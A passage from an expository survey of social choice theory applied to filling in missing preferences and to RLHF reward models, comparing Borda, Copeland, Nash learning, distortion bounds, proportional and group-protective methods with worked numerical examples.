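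certainty = ½ ∫ |f(x) − 1| dx, for x from 0 to 1

With no votes, the two densities are the same and certainty is 0. After one vote for the first alternative, f(x) = 2x. The area between this line and the flat one is 1/2, so certainty is 1/4.

The method multiplies each alternative's share of the votes by the certainty to get an estimated preference in each direction:

| Votes | Certainty | Preference for the first | Preference for the second | Difference |
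|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3–0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 7–6 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 10–3 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 13–0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 500–500 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Certainty rises with the number of votes and, for a fixed number of votes, falls as the split becomes more even. It measures confidence in the size of the split, not in which alternative is ahead, so a 7–6 result has slightly higher certainty than a 3–0 result, and a 500–500 tie has the highest certainty in the table.

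For this reason, the method ignores a pair if the certainty is below one threshold or the difference between the two preferences is below another. The second threshold removes the 7–6 and 500–500 results. Li and colleagues define the two preferences and the remaining uncertainty as three shares that add up to 1, but their formulas give that total only if no source is undecided.

The method ranks the alternatives by score. For each rival that passes both thresholds, it multiplies the alternative's margin over that rival in the neighbours' preferences by the estimated preference for the alternative over that rival. The alternative's score is the sum of these products. Li and colleagues describe the voting step as majority voting, but it is closer to a weighted form of Borda than to a majority vote on each pair, because adding up unweighted margins gives the Borda ranking.

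The difference matters for the missing comparison between B and C. Without thresholds, the thirteen neighbours give these scores:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| B | 2.98 |
| C | 0.79 |
| A | −0.68 |
| D | −0.84 |

The method predicts that the target prefers B to C, although the neighbours prefer C by 7 to 6. If the threshold is strict enough to exclude the 7–6 contests, only B's win over D remains, and B still ranks first. The method's order, B C A D, is the same as Borda's. This order contradicts three of the target's five stated answers because the algorithm builds the ranking only from the neighbours' preferences and has no step that restores those answers.

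Li and colleagues write that other common rules, including positional scoring, maximin and Bucklin, could replace majority voting. They did not test maximin or Bucklin, so their results provide no evidence of how well those two rules would predict missing preferences.

Their evidence for the weighting is also limited. Their simulations set the trust values according to the random noise added to the rankings, which a real collector would not know. Even with this advantage, the trust-based method found closer neighbours than the plain anchor method only when it looked for fewer than about 180 of them.

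They also tested the certainty weights, without trust values, on ballots from the Dublin West constituency in Ireland's 2002 election. The full data set contains 29,988 ballots covering nine candidates, but they used 8,700 because of memory limits. The weighted method scored higher than the unweighted version on both measures, and its scores varied less as the number of neighbours changed.

One of these measures adds up the method's own estimated preferences over the pairs in the predicted ranking and compares the total with the largest possible total. A method that builds its ranking from those estimates should do well on this measure even if the estimates are wrong. The other measure compares the prediction with the voter's actual ranking, but combines the result with the first measure. The Irish test therefore does not clearly show that certainty weights predict voters' preferences better.

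### Completing ballots with machine learning

A program can also learn patterns from all the ballots instead of choosing neighbours explicitly. For instance, a voter who ranks the Communists first and the Socialists second probably won't put the Conservatives third. *Conventional Machine Learning for Social Choice* (Doucette, Larson and Cohen, 2015) presents a method that uses logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, to complete ballots that list only a voter's top choices. It uses every ballot with at least two choices to learn how the first predicts the second, then fills in the second choice on ballots that lack one. Next, it learns to predict third choices from the first two, and it continues until every ballot is complete. Any voting rule can then choose a winner.

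This method still involves a kind of voting, because other people's ballots determine how the program fills a gap. Doucette and colleagues state a theorem that every classification method used this way is equivalent to some voting rule. For example, copying the missing part from a randomly chosen ballot is equivalent to making a random voter the dictator. Voters may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences to influence what the program predicts for others.

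Doucette and colleagues tested the method on elections in three Irish constituencies and eight votes held by Debian, a software project. They kept only the complete ballots, deleted lower choices in the same pattern as voters had omitted them, and used the method to fill in the gaps. They then compared the result with that of the original complete ballots. They did this 100 times for each election. Under Borda's rule, the method always found the true winner in ten of the eleven elections. In the other, Debian's 2007 vote, the top two were almost tied, and the method picked the runner-up about a quarter of the time.

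Doucette and Cohen (2016), in *A testbed to enable comparisons between competing approaches for computational social choice*, repeated the comparison with Copeland's rule. The table compares machine learning with minimax regret, which chooses the alternative that could fall least far short of the winner. In each cell, machine learning comes first:

| Constituency | Rule | Average places between the chosen and true winner | Correlation with the true ranking |
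|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin North | Borda | 0 / 0 | 0.82 / 0.96 |
| Dublin North | Copeland | 0 / 0 | 0.85 / 0.09 |
| Dublin West | Borda | 0 / 1.99 | 0.89 / 0.87 |
| Dublin West | Copeland | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.52 |
| Meath | Borda | 0 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.91 |
| Meath | Copeland | 3.54 / 0 | 0.74 / 0.46 |

Neither method is consistently better. In Meath, where two thirds of the preference information was missing, machine learning always found the Borda winner, but its Copeland winner was on average more than three places too low. One likely reason is that a small error in the completed ballots changes a Borda total only slightly but can reverse a close pairwise contest, and Copeland's rule depends only on who wins each contest.

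These tests measure whether the group's result is right, not whether the program completed each voter's ballot correctly. Doucette and Cohen prefer errors that cancel out across ballots to a smaller number that do not. That makes sense for choosing a group winner but not for making recommendations to individual customers, because an error in one customer's recommendation does not correct an opposite error in another's.

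The methods also tended to give popular candidates too many points and unpopular ones too few. This tendency was strongest in Dublin North, where voters' rankings were more varied than in Dublin West. It could be unfair to little-known candidates, because the program may treat obscurity as a sign of dislike.

Voting among neighbours can similarly exaggerate an option's popularity. Suppose 60 of 100 similar sources have compared x with y, and 36 of them prefer x. If the other 40 omitted the comparison at random, x is the best guess for each of them. But filling in x for all 40 turns a 36–24 lead into 76–24, although the true split is probably close to 60–40. A collector who wants the group's total should count each missing answer as 0.6 of a vote for x and 0.4 for y.

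## Reward models as voting rules

A chatbot can write far more answers than people could ever compare, so its developers also have to predict missing judgements. The usual method does not look for annotators with similar views. It pools everyone's comparisons and learns one score for each possible answer. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one.
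2. The developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score, to a large number of these choices.
3. They adjust the language model to write responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(an annotator prefers y to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 for y predicts that 73% of annotators prefer y. In the third step, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The developers choose β, and a higher value shifts more probability towards high-scoring responses.

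### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

Even when annotators really disagree, the fit returns a single score per response, so it acts as a voting rule. Three assumptions make it possible to work out which one:

- Every response is free to take any score, whatever the scores of the others.
- The data are unlimited, so the fit uses the exact share P(y, z) of annotators who prefer y to z.
- Both responses in each comparison come independently from the same distribution.

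The fit chooses the scores that minimise the average of −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all pairs. At the minimum, a tiny change in r(y) makes no difference to this average. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response y,

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z = average of P(y, z) over z

Here z is a random response from the distribution used for comparisons. The right side is y's Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a random rival. The left side is the fitted model's prediction of that score. This prediction rises with r(y), so the reward model ranks responses by Borda score.

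Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

Fitting the model to the thirteen-source table, with every pair equally common, gives scores of 0.27 for B, 0.12 for C, −0.12 for A and −0.27 for D, which is the Borda order. The fitted scores predict that 54% of sources prefer B to C, but only 46% do, and that 63% prefer B to D, but 77% do. The errors in B's three contests cancel, so B's average predicted share exactly matches its actual average.

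The third step of training can turn this small lead into a large one. If the original model writes B and C equally often, the trained model writes B 1.2 times as often as C when β is 1. When β is 30, it writes B about 110 times as often, so C nearly disappears.

### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. If the panels are large enough to reflect the whole population, every P(y, z) becomes 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of its contests it wins. The reward model then follows Copeland's rule, so it ranks C first instead of B for the thirteen sources.

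Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent projects intentionally use majority labels and treat disagreement between annotators as noise. They cite eight papers, including OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarisation and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI.

With small panels, the result lies between the two rules. If 60% of the population prefers y, the majority of a random panel of three prefers y 65% of the time, which is closer to 60% than to 100%. With one annotator per pair, taking the majority changes nothing, so the fit follows Borda.

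### Near-duplicate responses

A reward model also inherits Borda's sensitivity to clones, even if annotators have no preference between the copies. Suppose a language model writes B in six wordings. The thirteen sources compare each wording with A, C and D exactly as they compared B, and split evenly between any two wordings. Counting a tie as half a point per source, each wording of B gets 7 + 10 + 6 + 5 × 6.5 = 55.5 points, while C gets 7 + 7 + 6 × 7 = 56. C now has the highest score because it narrowly beats every wording of B, and most of its comparisons are with those wordings.

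Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, require that a reward model give a response and its near-duplicate nearly the same score, and that adding the near-duplicate barely change the other scores. They prove that the standard fit fails this test and propose giving less weight to responses in crowded regions. A response's weight is the probability that a random point in the space of possible responses is nearer to it than to any other response on the list. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If the four answers in the example are spread evenly through the space, the six wordings of B share a quarter of the total weight, and B again leads C.

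The guarantee requires annotators' preferences to change gradually between similar responses, so annotators must split almost evenly between near-duplicates. The earlier clone example against Borda's rule breaks this condition because all five sources ranked B above its slightly worse copy. Even if A has half the weight and B and its copy have a quarter each, B still scores higher than A, 57.5% to 55%.

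Halpern and colleagues point out that developers must also decide which responses count as similar. A correct calculation and a copy with one wrong digit may be nearly identical as text, but they are different answers.

### When the reward model overrules everyone

In practice, a reward model uses a single function to score every response, including ones that nobody has compared, so changing one score changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this restriction can make a reward model reverse a preference that every annotator shares. An unrestricted fit never does this, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score.

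Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one annotator. Here is a version with numbers. Two features describe each response, and the annotator's value for it is 0.1 times the first feature plus the second. The reward model must also be a weighted sum of the features, and the squares of its weights must add up to 1:

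| | First feature | Second feature | Annotator's value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The annotator prefers c to b, but the fitted model ranks b higher. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from b and c mainly in the first feature, so the model puts nearly all its weight on that feature. Ranking b and c in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss because they are so close together.

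This can happen without an imposed limit on the weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, training penalizes a large gap in scores whichever option it favors, so the disagreement keeps the weights small.

A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, some set of responses and voters still produces the failure. Their example for degree d needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer. These worst-case results don't show how often trained reward models overrule a unanimous preference.

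Hollender and Kraiczy also identify data for which a weighted sum of features never reverses a unanimous preference, as long as at least two voters differ. In these data, comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, and the two responses in each pair are always the same distance apart. Turning the reward model's weights towards a voter's own then always improves the fit for that voter. If the model contradicted a unanimous preference, its weights could be turned towards every voter's at once, so it could not have been the best fit.

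The result fails if distances vary with direction. Developers can rescale the distances, but covering every direction evenly is harder because they can only compare responses that exist. Even with ideal data, the reward model may contradict a majority, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a flaw. Following the majority on every pair would mean ignoring a 49% minority completely, then switching to its view once it reached 51%.

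Unanimity arguably matters most when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where a language model judges responses against a list of rules. Many annotators will rarely all agree, but one response can easily be worse than another on every principle, for example both less helpful and more toxic. It would be strange to give the worse response a higher reward.

According to Dong and colleagues, richer features create a trade-off. If the features can't distinguish two responses, the reward model has to score them equally, even if annotators prefer one. If the features can distinguish them, they may reveal a majority cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often smallest with a medium number of features. However, a richer model can always reproduce a simpler one's scores, so with unlimited data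 and perfect training it should fit at least as well. The advantage of a medium number of features presumably comes from limited data and imperfect training.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One way to handle cycles is to give up on scores. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to hold its own against any other model in pairwise comparisons. If P(π beats π′) is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response from model π to one from model π′, the method looks for the π that maximises

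the smallest value of P(π beats π′) over all models π′

For a fixed list of responses and no penalty for change, the solution is a maximal lottery. In the nine-source cycle, the trained model therefore writes A most often and B least, whereas Borda's rule ties A and B with 10 points each and puts C last with 7. A real language model has too many possible responses to calculate the lottery, so training approximates it by making the model compete against versions of itself.

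When there is a Condorcet winner, Nash learning always chooses it. For the thirteen sources it would always write C, even though C wins each contest by only one vote. Exact clones don't change what the model says, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are. Suppose A and B tie, and somebody adds a rewording of B that narrowly beats both. The new wording is then the Condorcet winner, so the model never writes A.

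### How much average satisfaction a rule can lose

If the aim is to satisfy people on average, a rule's distortion measures how far it can fall short. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each annotator gets a utility u between 0 and 1 from a response, and prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). The higher η is, the more reliably people choose the response they like better. Distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data.

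No rule can avoid some distortion if each annotator makes only one comparison. Suppose η = 5 and about 20% of annotators get 1 unit of utility from response a and nothing from the others. The remaining 80% get nothing from a and 0.1 from every other response. The minority almost always picks a, and the majority picks a rival 62% of the time, so a wins about half its contests. The rivals also split evenly with each other. Every entry in the pairwise table is therefore a tie, and no rule can use the table to identify a. But a gives people 0.2 units on average, and the others give 0.08. If there are many responses, a rule that picks one at random will nearly always miss a, so its distortion will be about 2.5.

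Gölz and colleagues show that the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee in this setting is

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about η/2 when η is large. Nash learning achieves it, and the proof is short. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the curve σ satisfies

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η

Averaging over annotators turns this into a statement about average utilities. The Nash model wins at least half its comparisons with any other model, including the one with the highest average utility, so the left side can't be negative on average. A quarter of the Nash model's average utility must then be at least ℓ times the highest possible average. The ratio of the highest average to the Nash model's is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the formula above.

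Reward-model training chooses the Borda winner when the model is unconstrained. The proof for this method has to use the inequality twice, and the resulting bound is the square of the previous one. When η is large, the method's distortion is at least about η, roughly double that of Nash learning.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Reward-model training, at most |
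|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable annotators make the problem worse. When choices are noisy, people with weak preferences often pick the response they like less, so the size of a majority partly reflects how strongly its members feel. This effect disappears as η grows.

The gap between the methods widens when the trained model has to stay close to the original one. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, the original model almost never writes response c, so training can only shift probability between a and b, but nearly all comparisons are against c. The majority gets 1 unit of utility from c, 1/η from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. With η = 10, a minority of 2 in 10,000 is enough to make b do slightly better than a against c. The reward model then ranks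 b above a, although a's average utility is about 500 times higher. Nash learning keeps its earlier guarantee here because it compares the models that training can reach.

This example depends on an extreme mismatch between the responses being compared and those the original model writes. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly reward-model training can perform when the original model also supplies the responses for comparison. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, is equivalent to reward-model training.

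### Proportional methods

If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, reward-model training and Nash learning both choose the first every time, unless the penalty for moving away from the original model prevents it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a model should instead give each response a probability roughly in line with the share of people who rank it first. Picking a person at random and using their favourite would do this exactly, but pairwise counts don't show how many people rank each response first.

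They do give an upper limit. Anyone who ranks x first also prefers it in its worst contest, so x's share of first places can't exceed its maximin score divided by the number of sources. Kim and colleagues therefore set each response's probability in proportion to its maximin score. For the thirteen sources, the result is:

| | Share ranking it first | Maximin score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
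| A | 46% | 6 | 27% |
| B | 38% | 6 | 27% |
| C | 15% | 7 | 32% |
| D | 0% | 3 | 14% |

Every response gets at least 59% of its proportional share, but D gets 14% even though nobody ranks it first. The method also has a setting that favours higher scores, and at its extreme it becomes the maximin rule. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner gives nothing to people with other favourites.

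Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred its choices to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for reward-model training and 77% for Nash learning. But it gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, whereas the other two methods gave some films nothing. They also trained a small language model on simulated votes about favourite colours. Its answers beat the original model's 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO, but it gave every colour at least 9% of its proportional share, while DPO gave at least one colour almost none. On general instructions the two methods differed less, partly because the researchers had to use another language model to estimate which group each response belonged to.

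Proportionality is attractive when people want different things, but not when some of them are wrong about a fact. If a tenth of annotators believe a false answer, a proportional model will give that answer one time in ten, which isn't fair to anyone.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect minorities. It maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied group, an egalitarian principle that shares the name maximin with the voting rule but is distinct from it. One weakness is that a group that is hard to please can determine the choice by itself. Suppose one response gives the majority 0.90 units of utility and a minority 0.30, while another gives them 0.40 and 0.31. The egalitarian principle selects the second, so the majority loses more than half its utility for a gain of 0.01 to the minority.

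Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by comparing each group's result with the best that any single policy could do for that group. They also let the model give different answers to people in different groups. If groups never overlapped, one could simply train for each group separately, but K overlapping groups can produce up to 2ᴷ combinations of memberships, most with very little data.

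Their algorithm keeps one candidate policy for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the policies for all the groups they belong to, and the user's single comparison updates each of them. With enough data, the distortion for every group is at most the optimal bound that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the model is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but achieving the bound for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about a hundred times as many users in total as for a group that includes everyone.

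Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They measured distortion within each group and averaged the worst result over many runs:

| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| Group-based algorithm | 1.08 |
| Coffee at random | 1.12 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 |
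| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Both methods that ignored groups raised average satisfaction, but left the worst-off group less satisfied than if coffee had been chosen at random. The authors chose the groups partly by judgement after looking at a separate sample of the ratings, so other groups might have gained less. The algorithm also needs each user's group memberships as input, and it protects only groups named in advance.

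Without group labels, one comparison per person reveals very little about who is worse off. If annotators split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or the two halves may have strong and opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that under some conditions two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart.

### Keeping several reward models

Developers can also fit several reward models instead of combining everyone's preferences into one score. They can sort annotators into groups by demographics or similar choices, and fit a model to each group. Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that needs no groups. It fits a small set of reward models so that, if 60% of annotators prefer y to z, models with about 60% of the total weight score y above z. This method handles cycles easily. For example, three reward models, one for each ranking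 in the smallest cycle, reproduce that cycle exactly.

More than one set of models may fit the same pairwise data perfectly. For example, two models with the rankings A B C and C B A produce the same pairwise table as two models with B A C and C A B. The first pair never puts B on top and the second never puts A on top, so the choice between them affects what people see.

A chatbot with several reward models could show a few different answers, write a statement that all the models score as acceptable, use the model that best matches the user, or pick a model at random each time. Matching each user comes closest to giving people what they want, and it removes much of the need for a voting rule. But it could reinforce people's existing views, so some researchers want to limit it. It also doesn't help when the answer given to one person affects others, for example when someone asks for instructions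 that could be used to hurt a neighbour.

### Whose judgements count

All these methods take the set of sources as given, but changing that set can matter more than changing the rule. If the two sources with the ranking C D B A were left out, A would be the first choice of 6 of the remaining 11. Plurality, maximin and Bucklin would then all elect A, the Condorcet loser among the original thirteen, and only Borda would still elect B.

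In practice, developers choose the sources. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, describes a team of about 40 contractors. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Anthropic asked annotators to judge responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and later replaced some human judgements with a language model's judgements based on written principles. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, it also asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft such principles. These practices are several years old, and developers may now use others.

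Written principles still leave a problem of aggregation. As Halpern and colleagues observe, a list of principles is itself the product of combining preferences, and someone has to decide what to do when two principles conflict. Treating principles as voters, as Hollender and Kraiczy do, also requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. The results in this section largely support them. A developer who fits one reward model has already chosen a voting rule, and is better off knowing which one and how it fails. But social choice theory usually takes the list of voters as given and treats them equally. Developers can use it to work out what follows from counting contractors, users or everyone a model affects, but not to decide which of them to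 count.

Others object to making preferences the target at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences don't capture everything people value, and that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role. On this view, an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, just as people expect a doctor to follow medical ethics even when patients would prefer a different prescription. This is a good reason not to settle every question by a vote among annotators, particularly if they reward flattery or confident mistakes. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate and agree on these standards, so somebody must decide who has a stake and what happens if they can't agree.
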